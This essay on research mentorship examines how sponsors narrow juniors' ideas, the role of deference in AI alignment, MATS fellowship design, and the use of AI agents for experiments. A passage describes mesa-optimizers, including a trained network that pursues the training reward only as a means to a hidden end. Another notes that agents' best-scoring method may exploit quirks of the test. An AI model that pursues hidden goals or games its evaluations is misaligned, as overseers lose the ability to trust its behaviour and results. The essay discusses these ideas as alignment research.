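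Yet the quick experiment may not show employers whether someone can work well without close supervision, which is what they most want to know. They told MATS that three-month projects are often too short to show this, so some wanted longer trials. Others proposed four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but would produce less research. A fellow on a four-week trial would have time to test only one of the three-week ideas in the example.

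Employers also suggested that a mentor they know write a standard assessment of each fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence. They learn little from ordinary academic references, because professors describe every student as brilliant. The assessment would help fellows whose projects fail, since a mentor could give them high marks for choosing and testing an idea well even if it turned out to be wrong. This would be valuable because, according to the interviews, having worked with someone or hearing about them from a trusted colleague counts for more in this field than publications do. It would work only if mentors were willing to give some fellows low marks.

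### When AI agents can run the experiments

A senior researcher with an idea that is quick to test but unlikely to work may no longer need a junior researcher to test it. AI agents that Anthropic assigned to the weak-to-strong problem scored far higher than its human researchers on a small test.

Using AI agents to test long shots changes the bargain between senior and junior researchers because an agent has no career to lose. A senior who has agents test ten long shots must pay for the computing and check the results, but doesn't need to compensate anyone for years spent on failed projects.

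Agents aren't necessarily cheap. MATS offers fellows on technical tracks up to $16,000 a month for computing, two and a half times their stipend. An agent running large experiments will need much of the same computing, so replacing the fellow saves only part of the cost.

The weak-to-strong test also suits agents unusually well because every attempt gets a numerical score, so an agent can try a method, check the score and adjust. But a method that scores well may depend on peculiarities of the test, which may be why the agents' best method brought no clear gain on a production model. The comparison with human researchers is therefore weak evidence that agents do better alignment research in general, and its result also depends on how much time and computing power each side had. A new research agenda whose value experts dispute has no comparable score, so a senior researcher who wants to explore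 one still needs a person with good judgment.

The employers MATS interviewed expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. In a comment under the report, MATS added that AI companies still want iterators but admit that automation will largely replace iterators' skills in a few years. The interviewees also said that senior engineers get more out of AI tools because they notice badly designed code, whereas juniors often accept it and produce programs that someone has to rewrite.

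Juniors can use agents too. If agents let the fellow in the earlier example test eight ideas instead of four in 12 weeks, the chance of at least one success rises from 19 to 34 percent. The fellow could instead use the time saved to work on a problem that takes longer. Either way, the fellow's job is increasingly to decide which experiments are worth running and whether to believe the results.

That calls for research taste, which the interviewees considered perhaps the most important skill and the hardest to develop. Juniors have learned it partly by running experiments for someone who already had it, and agents are taking over some of those experiments. A mentor could have the fellow choose what the agents test and write down the results they expect beforehand, and the two could go over the wrong predictions at their weekly meeting. This would take more of the mentor's time than giving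 the agents instructions directly, and mentors' time is what these programs have least of.

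## How a sponsor's taste narrows what juniors try

A junior who works beside a sponsor for a year picks up some of the sponsor's research taste and learns which ideas the sponsor dislikes. When the sponsor also controls the junior's salary, protection or next recommendation, the junior may drop one of those ideas without finding anything wrong with it.

Narrowing happens when a sponsor's preferences keep juniors from trying projects they would otherwise have tried. It can happen even when the sponsor is kind and never forbids anything. It weakens the case for sponsorship, which began with Kitcher's argument for spreading researchers over rival approaches, because a sponsor whose juniors all take the same approach adds long shots to the field without spreading them across approaches.

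### Telling narrowing from guidance

Suppose a student wants to build a sensor for a rare gas, and her professor shows her that the background noise would be a thousand times stronger than the signal. If she checks the calculation and gives up the idea, he has guided her, because she would have done the same if she had found the calculation in a textbook. But his taste narrows what she tries if he says only that the idea is boring and she gives it up because he decides who gets a fourth year of funding.

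In both cases the student ends up working on something else, so an outsider can't tell which happened by looking at her project. A better test is whether the junior could pursue a long shot the sponsor dislikes and keep the support. Steven Chu kept his salary and laboratory at Bell Labs even though his managers thought his positronium experiment was impossible. But the same company barred Karl Jansky from continuing his radio astronomy.

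A sponsor who dislikes a project may withdraw some kinds of support but not others. A professor might keep paying a student, for example, but stop mentioning her work to colleagues. An honest sponsor can say so in advance ("I'll fund this for a year, but I won't recommend it to anyone"), so the junior can decide whether funding without the sponsor's endorsement is enough.

A sponsor who would support a project they dislike, but has never said so, can narrow a junior's choices as much as one who would refuse, because the junior doesn't know the support is available.

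A sponsor who fails the test can narrow what juniors try, but may not have harmed the field yet. Some refusals also have little to do with taste. A chemist with no telescope can't sponsor astronomy, and may reasonably decline to supervise work they can't judge.

### Four ways it happens

Much of the narrowing happens before the junior arrives. Since MATS mentors help choose who joins their streams, most fellows probably start out wanting to do roughly what their mentor wants. They would pass the test easily, because they don't want to take a bet the mentor dislikes. To detect this narrowing, one would have to ask whether the mentor would have accepted an equally able applicant with a different idea. Mentors have good reason to prefer familiar work, since they can help more with it. But if every mentor in a field selects this way, some ideas never get a sponsor.

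A sponsor can also narrow what juniors try by filling their time with assigned work. A fellow who spends a whole program on an assigned project has no time for their own idea, even though nobody has rejected it. Doctoral students have longer, but an assigned project can easily expand to fill five years.

A sponsor's judgment of finished work especially affects long shots, because they usually fail and the junior then depends on the sponsor's account of why. Suppose the sponsor's favorite project has a 5 percent chance of success, the junior's own idea has an 8 percent chance, and success at either guarantees the junior's next job. If the favorite project fails, the sponsor writes a warm letter, which gives the junior a 60 percent chance of a job. If the junior's own idea fails, the sponsor writes a cool letter, which gives a 30 percent chance. The junior's chance of a job is then 62 percent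 with the sponsor's project and about 36 percent with their own. To match the sponsor's project, the junior's idea would need about a 46 percent chance of success, which is too high for a long shot.

Sponsors may write such letters without meaning to punish anyone. If they thought an idea was poor from the start, its failure seems to prove them right, while the failure of an idea they liked seems like bad luck. Some evidence suggests that mentors value protégés who resemble them. In a 1981 study by Blackburn, Chapman and Cameron, 62 highly productive mentors named their most successful protégés and overwhelmingly chose people whose careers were essentially identical to their own. Those protégés may really have been the most successful, or the mentors may have defined success by their own careers.

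Finally, juniors don't propose ideas that they expect the sponsor to reject. This is the hardest kind of narrowing to detect. Rejected proposals and applicants leave a record, but an idea that a student considered for an afternoon and never mentioned does not, so the sponsor can truthfully say that they have hardly ever refused anyone.

Suppose a group of juniors has 20 ideas in a year. The sponsor would like 12 of them and dislike the other eight. The juniors guess the sponsor's reaction correctly three times in four and mention only the ideas they expect the sponsor to like. They propose nine ideas the sponsor likes and two the sponsor doesn't. The sponsor approves nine of the 11 and feels open-minded. But the juniors have kept nine ideas to themselves, including three the sponsor would have liked.

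Juniors get better at guessing what a sponsor will approve as they get to know the sponsor, so refusals should become rarer even if the sponsor's taste stays as restrictive. A low refusal rate is therefore poor evidence that a sponsor gives juniors freedom.

### Ten long shots that rest on one premise

If a sponsor has ten juniors whose projects each have an independent 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 percent. Suppose instead that the sponsor likes only projects that rely on one premise, such as that a particular protein causes a disease. There is a 50 percent chance that the premise is wrong, in which case every project fails. If it is right, each project has a 20 percent chance of success.

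Each junior still has a 10 percent chance of success overall, but the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds has fallen to about 45 percent. If the premise is right, each has a 20 percent chance, and the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. But the premise is right only half the time. Twenty juniors would raise the overall chance only to 49 percent, and no number of them could raise it above 50.

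The average number of successes is one in either case, but with a shared premise successes come together, so the chance of two or more is slightly higher, at 31 percent compared with 26. A field therefore loses nothing on average from a shared premise if it values a second success as much as the first, but it does lose if one success would be enough, as when several groups are looking for the same cure. The juniors also face the danger that, if the shared premise is wrong, they will all be looking for jobs at the same time with the same discredited specialty.

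The sponsor can avoid much of the loss by letting some juniors work on unrelated ideas.

| What the ten juniors work on | Chance of at least one success | Average number of successes |
|---|---|---|
| Ten unrelated ideas, each with a 10% chance | 65% | 1 |
| Ten projects that share the premise | 45% | 1 |
| Five that share the premise, five unrelated with a 10% chance | 61% | 1 |
| Five that share the premise, five unrelated with a 5% chance | 49% | 0.75 |

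In the last row, the unrelated ideas are only half as promising as the sponsor's, but the laboratory is still slightly more likely to have at least one success than if everyone shared the premise. The tenth junior on the shared premise adds only about 1.3 percentage points to the laboratory's chance. A junior with an unrelated idea would add more, even if that idea had only a 2.4 percent chance of working. So a sponsor can have a good reason to back an idea even when they correctly believe it is worse than their own.

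How much a sponsor's narrow taste harms the field depends on the other sponsors. If ten sponsors each have ten juniors and their premises are unrelated, the chance that all 100 juniors fail is about 0.3 percent. If all ten sponsors share one premise, it is about 50 percent. Narrow sponsors therefore do little harm as long as they disagree with one another and juniors can choose among them. They do much more harm in a small field, or in one where most sponsors trained in the same few laboratories.

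### Do juniors do better away from their mentors' topics?

Nobody seems to have measured narrowing directly. The closest large studies compare juniors who stayed near their mentors' subjects with juniors who moved away.

*Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020), the study of future prizewinners' students, also examined how much the protégés' topics differed from their mentors' and what share of their papers they had written with their mentors. Protégés whose topics differed more were more likely to win prizes, to enter the US National Academy of Sciences and to become superstars, defined as scientists who had done both and were among the most cited quarter of their field. Those who had written a larger share of their papers with their mentors were less likely to do any of these.

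The paper's table and text give different figures for how much joint papers matter. Even by the smaller figure, the odds of winning a prize were less than a quarter as high for a protégé who wrote every paper with the mentor as for one who wrote none with the mentor. Ma and colleagues suggest that many joint papers may make a protégé look less independent. If so, some juniors may lose recognition because readers credit the mentor, however good the juniors' topics are.

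Kellogg Insight quotes Uzzi as saying that it is "incumbent upon the mentee to branch out". A student whose funding depends on the mentor may not be free to follow this advice, though it is sensible for someone with a secure job.

Xing, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The independence paradox in scientific careers*, found that moving away from a mentor's topics helps only up to a point. They studied more than 500,000 mentor-mentee pairs in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. For each pair, they linked two papers whenever a later paper cited both, which usually means that the two cover related topics. They then counted the average number of links separating the mentee's papers from the mentor's, with more links meaning less similar topics.

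In all three fields, mentees at a moderate distance from their mentors had more citations over their careers than those who stayed very close or went very far. The same inverted U appeared when the researchers measured distance by the wording of titles and abstracts instead of by citations. Ma and colleagues could not have found such a peak, because their model assumed that each further step away from the mentor had the same effect on the odds of success. The two results are compatible if few mentees in the earlier study went past the peak.

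Xing and colleagues also divided each mentor's topics into primary ones, where the mentor published most, and secondary ones. Mentees rarely had more impact than their mentors in the primary topics. In chemistry, about 37 percent had more impact than their mentor in the secondary topics but not in the primary ones, while only 1 percent did the reverse. The mentees who overtook their mentors tended to start strongly in the secondary topics and then add new topics. A mentor's side interests may suit juniors well because the mentor knows enough to help and has less of a lead.

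The decline at large distances has at least two explanations. Mentees who move far from familiar topics may do worse work or have trouble reaching a new audience. They may also lose access to the mentor's contacts and resources, which Xing and colleagues mention as a likely cause. In that case, narrowing would cause some of the decline, because juniors would lose support by leaving the sponsor's area. The study can't show how the same juniors would have done if their sponsors had kept supporting them.

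In a third study, *Advisor–Advisee Research Overlap and Its Implications for Scientists’ Early-Career Performance*, Ding, Liu and colleagues followed 11,289 American biomedical scientists who trained in 5,632 laboratories between 1985 and 2009 and later ran their own. Over their first ten years of independence, those whose research overlapped more with their advisor's were more likely to win the main NIH research grant, and they won more of these grants and more money. They also published more and had more highly cited papers.

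The researchers compared advisors of different standing and concluded that this result probably came mainly from tacit knowledge rather than the advisor's fame. Tacit knowledge passes more easily between people who work on similar things. They also found no sign that more overlap made the juniors' early papers less disruptive, meaning less likely to turn later research away from what came before. This is evidence against the fear that juniors who stay close to their advisors can only do derivative work.

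Differences in how long the studies followed people probably explain much of the disagreement. Ding and colleagues looked at the first decade and mainly at grants, while the other two studies looked at prizes or citations over much longer periods. This fits the slow start of the future prizewinners' students and of the more autonomous doctoral students in Shibayama's study. A junior who needs a grant within five years may therefore be right to stay close to the sponsor, even if moving away would produce better work within 20. Grant reviewers then reinforce the sponsor's taste, so a sponsor who wants juniors to explore has to help them through those early years.

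### Who enters a field after a star dies

If people avoid some ideas because an eminent scientist is present, some of those ideas should appear once that scientist is gone. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, examined what happened after 452 eminent life scientists died while still active in research, at a median age of 61. Each had worked in several small subfields, which the researchers identified with a program that finds papers with similar words and keywords. They compared 3,076 of these subfields with 31,142 similar ones whose eminent scientist had not died.

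After a star researcher died, the number of papers in the subfield by the star's former co-authors fell by about 21 percent compared with the other subfields. Papers by people who had never worked with the star rose by 8.6 percent. The largest increase, about 38 percent, was in their papers that reached the most cited 1 percent, while the number in the least cited quarter didn't rise. The new papers dealt with the subfield's main questions but drew on newer ideas and work from elsewhere.

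The stars apparently hadn't been blocking anyone, since only three of the 452 sat on NIH grant review panels in the five years before their deaths, and another three edited journals. Yet papers by non-collaborators rose by about 13 percent after the death of a star with an above-average citation record. After the death of a less cited star, they rose by only about 4 percent, which could be chance. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. This comparison can't prove that eminence was the cause, but it fits the idea that people drop projects because they expect a poor reception, even when no one has refused them.

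But a star's effect on outsiders differs from a sponsor's influence over juniors. Most of the newcomers were scientists from other subfields. They weren't necessarily young, and they hadn't depended on the star for a salary. Some may have stayed away because they expected the star to solve the best problems first, which would be a reasonable response to the star's ability rather than the star's taste.

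After a star died, the star's co-authors published less in the subfield, which counts against the hope that the star's juniors would flourish once they were free. The study counted only papers within the subfield, so some co-authors may have left for work they preferred. However, earlier research found that the output of dead stars' co-authors fell overall, which suggests that they had lost something valuable. The co-authors included established colleagues as well as students, so this doesn't show what happened to juniors in particular.

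The newcomers' total research output stayed the same, so they must have done less in other subfields. An early version of the paper concluded that stars hold on to their position "a bit too long". The published version adds that the stars' net contribution to society over their careers was probably positive.

### Why distance from a mentor is a poor measure of narrowing

All these studies measured topics or collaboration, and none measured what mentors wanted. A professor may be delighted when a student leaves their subject, or may oppose an unusual method that the student wants to use within it. How far a student moves from the professor's topic therefore doesn't show whether the professor approved of the work. The findings bear on narrowing only if mentors tend to prefer their own topics. Many probably do, but these studies don't show how many.

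Survivorship bias is another serious problem. Xing and colleagues included only scientists with at least 20 papers, and their main comparisons used people whose careers could have lasted 30 years or more. They acknowledge that they can't count juniors who tried to become independent early and then left academia. Ding and colleagues included only people who became lab heads.

Suppose 100 juniors stay close to their mentors and 60 remain in science, each producing 100 units of value. Another 100 move away, and only 30 remain, each producing 150. Among those who remain, the juniors who moved away look 50 percent better, but they produced 4,500 units in total, compared with 6,000 from those who stayed close.

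Some evidence suggests that moving away from a mentor's subject makes a junior researcher less likely to stay in academia. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, studied 18,856 life scientists who had both a doctoral and a postdoctoral mentor. They counted scientists as having stayed in academia if they later trained at least one student or postdoctoral researcher. About 60 percent never did. Those who did had been closer in subject to both mentors, judging by papers they hadn't written together. Of the two, only closeness to the postdoctoral mentor still helped predict who stayed once the researchers accounted for other differences.

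Juniors were also more likely to stay in academia if their two mentors differed from each other. Liénard and colleagues think the most successful juniors combine ideas from mentors with different expertise. Combining ideas this way may be a safer route to originality than working outside every mentor's field, since each mentor can still understand part of the work.

Combining very different ideas is also risky, however. Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, studied more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related parts of physics and chemistry. Having several supervisors helped students on average. But when the supervisors' expertise was more varied, students were more likely to train many students later, and also more likely to train none. One would expect this pattern if varied supervision encouraged long shots. A study limited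 to survivors would include only the successes.

Survivorship also affects Ma and colleagues' finding about joint papers. They measured the share of a protégé's work that the mentor had co-authored. Someone who leaves research soon after a doctorate has usually written most of their few papers with the advisor, while someone with a 40-year career has had more time to write with other people. A long and successful career can therefore cause a low share of joint papers, as well as result from one.

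Ability could also explain the results. A very able student is more likely to have an original idea, to have the confidence to leave the mentor's topic, and to win a prize. When Ma and colleagues compared future prizewinners with others, they matched mentors carefully to deal with this problem. But they didn't match students who moved away from their mentor's topic with equally able students who stayed on it, so the finding about topics rests on weaker evidence than the finding about mentors.

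Citations and prizes are also imperfect signs of value. Xing and colleagues admit that their method favors popular topics. A junior at a moderate distance from the mentor may collect citations from two established groups of readers, while one who starts something entirely new has nobody to cite them for years. Moderate distance might therefore maximize citations without producing the most valuable long shots.

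Together, the studies give a junior some reason to move gradually away from the sponsor's main topic after learning what the sponsor can teach. They don't show how many good projects sponsors' preferences have prevented.

### When the sponsor's filter is right

Most long-shot ideas are bad, and juniors have less experience recognizing the bad ones. A sponsor who discourages 50 ideas in a career may have saved juniors from wasting several years on each of 49 bad ones. Even the managers who stopped Arthur Ashkin's work at Bell Labs had good reason.

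A sponsor's taste can be worth having even if it rules out some good ideas. Suppose juniors have 100 ideas, of which five are worth pursuing, and there is enough money for 20. If juniors choose at random, they will pursue one good idea on average. Now suppose a sponsor rejects 80 percent of the bad ideas but also, by mistake, one of the five good ones. That leaves 19 bad ideas and four good ones. If juniors choose 20 of those 23 at random, they will pursue about three and a half good ideas on average, more than three times as many as without the sponsor.

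Screening by a sponsor helps only if the sponsor can tell good ideas from bad ones. If one idea in 20 is good and the sponsor rejects four fifths of the good and bad alike, one in 20 of the remaining ideas is still good, and the only change is that they suit the sponsor's taste better. Mentors who later won prizes seem to have had taste worth following, though their students probably benefited from learning a way of choosing problems rather than from taking on the mentor's favorite ones.

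Like Sam Morgan at Bell Labs, sponsors rarely learn which good ideas they discouraged, so they may get better at avoiding bad projects but not at recognizing good ones.

The damage from these mistakes depends on whether other sponsors make the same ones. If a junior can approach five sponsors who each wrongly reject a fifth of good ideas, the chance that all five reject a particular good idea is about 1 in 3,000 when their mistakes are independent, but 1 in 5 when they share the same taste. Almost everyone who reviewed Katalin Karikó's grant applications doubted mRNA, so asking more reviewers from the same community would probably not have helped her much.

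### Keeping the filter with less narrowing

A sponsor can give an honest opinion of an idea without making support depend on it. For example, a lab head with ten juniors could promise that two of them may pursue any project they can defend, with the same pay and the same kind of recommendation letter if it fails. The head would still argue against ideas they thought were bad. Using the figures above, the laboratory's chance of at least one success would rise from 45 to about 53 percent if eight juniors worked on the shared premise and two worked on unrelated ideas, each with a 10 percent chance.

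The sponsor has to promise a recommendation letter as well as funding, because a junior whose project fails needs both. A sponsor who disliked the idea can still describe how well the junior tested it, and might ask a colleague who liked it to write a second letter.

A sponsor could ask juniors for ideas before describing their own interests, so that juniors share ideas they would otherwise keep to themselves. A mentorship program could do this earlier, by having applicants write down two or three ideas before they see the list of mentors. The program could then compare those ideas with what the fellows end up doing. Some of the differences would come from good advice, and the fellows could say which ones.

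## The dispute over deference in AI alignment

AI alignment researchers disagree about how far juniors should defer to seniors. Deference means adopting a senior's view because it is the senior's, without checking the reasons for it. Juniors can defer about what is true, such as how likely AI systems are to deceive their developers, and about which projects are worth doing. A junior could follow a senior's advice on projects while doubting the senior's understanding of the problem, and part of the dispute is about how long anyone can keep doing both.

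### Shevlane's advice to new researchers

Toby Shevlane argued bluntly for working on what senior researchers want. He was finishing a doctorate in AI governance, the study of how companies and governments should control AI, and had spent about two and a half years at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. He advised new researchers to think like start-up founders, who find out what customers want before they build much. For a researcher, the customers are other researchers, especially respected ones.

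His reasons are that 80 to 100 percent of a beginner's project ideas are bad and that hardly anyone reads a beginner's work. Ideally a senior researcher would suggest a project, but senior researchers have little time and may not want to give their best ideas to someone who might execute them badly. So he recommends writing down at least ten ideas and asking a senior researcher to rank the best few. He also recommends extending existing work, going wherever an experienced researcher offers supervision, and taking on laborious tasks such as collecting data. He thinks a beginner is probably too inexperienced to find an idea that everyone else has missed.

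Shevlane's career mostly fits this advice. He mentioned in a meeting that he doubted a common argument for publishing AI models, that openness helps defenders more than attackers. Allan Dafoe, a senior colleague, was excited, and they wrote a successful paper together. But colleagues were lukewarm about his later idea that developers could let people use a powerful model without giving them a copy. Shevlane wrote that paper anyway, and people became enthusiastic when they saw a draft. He says he had enough experience by then to trust himself a little more. The episode suggests that seniors can misjudge an idea from a short description, which is all they get when they rank a list of ten.

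The list could reduce narrowing, at least at first, because a junior researcher who has to fill it may include ideas they would otherwise keep to themselves.

In 2023 a commenter defended deference in response to a post about how MATS tries to limit it. The commenter argued that beginners who don't learn from experienced people learn from other beginners, which fills the field with naive opinions. They added that anyone who thinks the field is making progress should expect it to contain more and more people worth learning from. The commenter wanted more mentors who were willing to teach and didn't think of deference as bad.

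### Are beginners' ideas really that bad?

Jan Kulveit, another researcher, objected that Shevlane was generalizing from himself and from AI governance, where seniors can divide large questions into smaller ones and hand them to juniors. Kulveit thought this worked less well in a field that hadn't yet agreed on its basic questions. He also thought some young researchers have great ideas and should pursue them without adopting most seniors' taste. In his view, the best work by young alignment researchers came from curiosity and reasoning from first principles.

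A defender of Shevlane's advice replied that more than 95 percent of new doctoral students in AI at Berkeley have bad ideas, and predicted that over 80 percent of graduates would call their first ideas significantly worse than their later ones. Kulveit objected that people usually improve, so the useful question is whether those graduates wish they had spent more time on seniors' ideas and less on their own. Nobody had run either survey, and both sides were guessing from the students they knew.

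The defender gave three reasons why beginners' ideas are bad: they don't know the existing work, they misunderstand what the field is trying to do, or they lack hands-on experience. A senior researcher can explain the existing work and the field's aims in a conversation, and a junior who checks the explanation and agrees with it hasn't deferred to anyone. Experience is harder to pass on, so the case for deference is stronger when a junior lacks it.

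One compromise was to defer to experts for about three years and then trust one's own intuitions. Kulveit thought three years was long enough to replace those intuitions. A student who arrives with an unusual question might take up a neighboring one that has supervisors and journals, and later find the original question childish. He suspected this had delayed quantum information theory by decades, because physicists told curious students to calculate and leave the meaning of quantum mechanics alone. The defender thought this sounded like a just-so story but accepted that people sometimes forget the question that brought them into a field.

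Kulveit's worry is hard to test because students who give up a question will say that they now know better, whether the question was good or bad. A junior researcher could at least write the question down on arrival, with their reasons for caring about it, and reread it three years later to see whether anything they have learned answers it.

### How four juniors came to write about mesa-optimizers

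Kulveit's main example of good work by juniors was *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), a paper on mesa-optimizers. The defender thought it supported Shevlane instead, because the junior authors had talked a great deal with senior researchers.

Training a neural network is a search in which a program adjusts the network's internal settings until the network scores well on an objective that the programmers chose. The finished network might itself search, for example by comparing possible plans and picking the one that scores best on some objective represented inside it. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer and point out that its objective may differ from the one the programmers used.

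Suppose programmers train a network to find its way through mazes by rewarding it for reaching a door, and all the doors in training are red. A network that looks for doors and a network that looks for red things will get the same reward, so training won't favor either one. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the network that looks for red things will go to one of those objects instead of a door. The paper calls the problem of preventing this mismatch inner alignment. Choosing a training objective that matches what people want is outer alignment. In the most worrying case, a network learns what the training rewards and aims for it only as a means to some other end.

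Evan Hubinger was an undergraduate at Harvey Mudd College when the work began. In Future of Life Institute's *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals*, he recalls going to a conference and meeting staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had worked on alignment since long before the field became popular. They invited him to do a programming internship, and he then attended MIRI's summer program for aspiring researchers. People there were talking about "optimization daemons", an earlier name for much the same concern, and he and some other participants decided to investigate it. Joar Skalse, another of the four main authors, was also at the program in 2018, according to Pace (2019), *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018*. The other two authors were Chris van Merwijk and Vladimir Mikulik.

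The first four authors contributed equally. The fifth, Scott Garrabrant, was an established MIRI researcher. MIRI supported the research, and the paper thanks many people for comments on drafts, including Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher then at OpenAI, and Jan Leike, who was later on OpenAI's Superalignment team.

The problem came from seniors. MIRI's *New paper* (2019) acknowledges that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, and Christiano had already raised similar concerns. But the juniors thought the seniors' "daemons" framework might be misleading, partly because it made the systems sound too human, and said they hoped to replace it. They also wrote a long theoretical analysis, the kind of work Shevlane thinks beginners are least suited to.

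Nothing in Hubinger's account suggests that a senior researcher chose the project for him. He worked with Christiano at OpenAI only after the paper, and because of it. So the paper is good evidence for asking senior researchers for comments, which both sides recommend, but poor evidence for letting them choose the project. It also helped that the authors were at MIRI, where people discussed the problem over the summer and could introduce them to good critics. A student who was just as curious but hadn't been invited might never have heard of the problem.

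A single success can't show how often curiosity pays off. People at the 2018 program wrote 28 posts on one day in July, and judging curiosity as a guide would also require knowing what became of those ideas. The paper appeared about eleven months later, so a 12-week fellowship would have been too short to finish it.

### Wentworth's charge that the field rewards easy problems

In December 2024 John Wentworth, an alignment theorist, argued that most of the field was "streetlighting", meaning that researchers choose problems they can make progress on, whether or not solving them would make advanced AI safe. The word comes from a joke about a drunk who has lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there.

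He imagines two new researchers. Alice works on how to get an AI system to report what it knows, even if someone has tampered with the sensors people would use to check. Bob works on having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. After a few months Alice understands why her problem is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to policy work. Bob has some small results, so he feels encouraged and funders keep paying him. If this happens across the field, most of the remaining researchers will work on problems like Bob's, even if problems like Alice's matter more.

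Nobody in this story needs to defer to anyone. The funders can see Alice's lack of results but not her effort. A sponsor who had followed her work could vouch for her, but would probably do so only if they also thought the problem was worth another year.

Wentworth also suggests that researchers glimpse the central difficulty, flinch because they see no way to start on it, turn to an easier problem and then find reasons why that problem matters. He admits that he is speculating about other people's thoughts and being unfair to many of them. He also assumes in this piece that most of the field is working on the wrong problems, and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. A junior researcher who abandoned a project only because of this claim would be deferring to Wentworth.

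He proposed recruiting people with about as much technical knowledge as a physics postdoc and letting them form a community mostly separate from the existing one. He blamed student clubs in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, for supplying people without enough training. A reply from the perspective of MATS disputed this on the grounds that only about 20 percent of its fellows in the previous four programs had been undergraduates, and about half of those it accepted were working professionals.

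Other critics questioned whether anyone knows which problems are the hard ones. Theorists' lists differ, so most must be partly wrong, and a researcher who refuses to be distracted may spend years on an irrelevant problem. One critic thought the field's biggest mistake was doing too much theory and waiting too long to experiment on real models. Another pointed out that many academics had dismissed larger language models as a distraction from true intelligence, but those models led to much more capable systems. Interpretability might prove equally important. Wentworth partly agreed. He thought interpretability could plausibly solve the core problems if the field had about ten times as many years as it seemed to have.

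These replies weaken the claim that a few theorists already know which problems matter most. They do less to weaken the story of Alice and Bob, because funders can favor quick results even if nobody knows. One junior researcher in the discussion reported burning out from trying to produce papers and being happier after stopping. The researcher would have stopped sooner if not for short-term grants that required visible progress.

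A physics student with no project in mind also asked whether to apply to MATS, and participants disagreed. One critic warned that the program would pressure the student toward fashionable topics, both during it and afterward, and thought the student would be better off with $30,000 a year to think independently. A defender replied that mentors and peers are valuable because they find the flaws in new ideas. But the defender agreed that fellows shouldn't have to write competitive grant applications so early. The defender wanted to let some fellows explore for one or two years without conditions, which would have given Alice a chance to find out whether she was permanently stuck.

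### What academics say about the field's insularity

A field can also become narrow because its members mostly talk to one another. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes researchers who share offices, homes, friends and funders in the San Francisco Bay Area and London. It argues that they have concentrated on a few topics when they should have diversified. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which also funds MATS and much of the rest of the field.

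David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, said that until quite recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to that of people being recruited to a religion. Alignment researchers gave Krueger three reasons for not publishing in academic venues: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy.

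The clearest complaint concerns interpretability, especially the detailed kind called mechanistic interpretability. Researchers who study language processing told the publication Transformer that newcomers ignore academic work and so reinvent existing methods. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest "misguided" and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. But Saphra and a coauthor wrote in 2024 that some academics had also taken up the subject, because students needed advisors and funders needed people to fund. The week Transformer published its article, Google DeepMind said it was pulling back from some interpretability work.

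Transformer also interviewed a former OpenAI employee, who said the company's review of papers before publication shaped which projects people took on, since nobody wants to put a lot of time into something they may not be able to publish. This is a direct report that people never start some projects because they expect a refusal, but it comes from one anonymous source and concerns a company's public relations more than a sponsor's taste.

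Moving alignment research into universities would not solve all of this. Adam Gleave, who founded the alignment nonprofit FAR.AI, said academic computer science isn't set up to cover the enormous cost of training leading models. Peer review is slow, and some overworked reviewers hand the job to a chatbot. Outsiders can still notice an assumption that everyone in the field shares, so a junior researcher with an unfashionable idea may gain from discussing it with an academic as well as a mentor.

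### When agreement is a good sign

Researchers may gather around a topic because it is the most promising one. Wentworth himself said in an interview that he, Garrabrant and Christiano had started from extremely different directions and ended up working on basically the same problem, where the concepts people use to understand the world come from. A reader of the interview concluded that people who independently find the same approach most promising should stick with it rather than spread out just for diversity.

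Agreement among researchers is stronger evidence the more independently they reached it. Suppose exactly one of two approaches will work, and each researcher has a 60 percent chance of picking it. If three researchers choose separately and all pick the same one, the chance that it is right rises to about 77 percent. If one chooses and the other two copy, the chance stays at 60 percent.

The difference can change how a small field should divide its researchers, even though outsiders can't tell the two situations apart. Suppose the field has ten researchers and the same rate of progress as in the earlier example, and these percentages are the most that each approach could achieve. By Kitcher's formula, all ten should work on the favored approach if the three choices were independent. If two of the three were copying, seven should work on it and three on the alternative.

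Agreement among researchers is a reason to concentrate effort on the agenda they favor if they developed their views separately, but it is very weak evidence if they are fellows whom a mentor chose because they liked the mentor's agenda. Real cases usually lie between the two, because senior researchers read each other's work and talk at the same events. Juniors who want to know how much weight to give a consensus could ask several seniors what first convinced them. If they all name the same essay, their agreement may add little to the evidence in that essay.

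### What MATS did about deference

In *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (2023), MATS responded to the criticism that programs like its own could fill the field with people who repeat their mentors' opinions, and set out several safeguards. It told fellows to "download but don't defer", meaning to learn how their mentor sees the problem without simply adopting that view. In answer to the commenter who favored deference, MATS said that the field gets overconfident beginners who repeat old mistakes if nobody learns from experts, but gets stuck with the experts' assumptions if everybody defers to them.

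The slogan is good advice about beliefs, but it doesn't cover what happens to a fellow who acts on a disagreement. A fellow who needs the mentor's endorsement for an extension can understand the mentor's view, privately reject it and still propose the project the mentor wants.

MATS also required each fellow to submit a research plan one month into the in-person part of the program. The plan had to name the danger the project addressed, explain how the research would help, and list outputs and deadlines. Writing the plan can reveal that a fellow has copied the mentor's reasoning without understanding it. But the plan covers only the project the fellow chose, so MATS could have learned more about narrowing by also asking fellows to describe the best project they had rejected and explain why.

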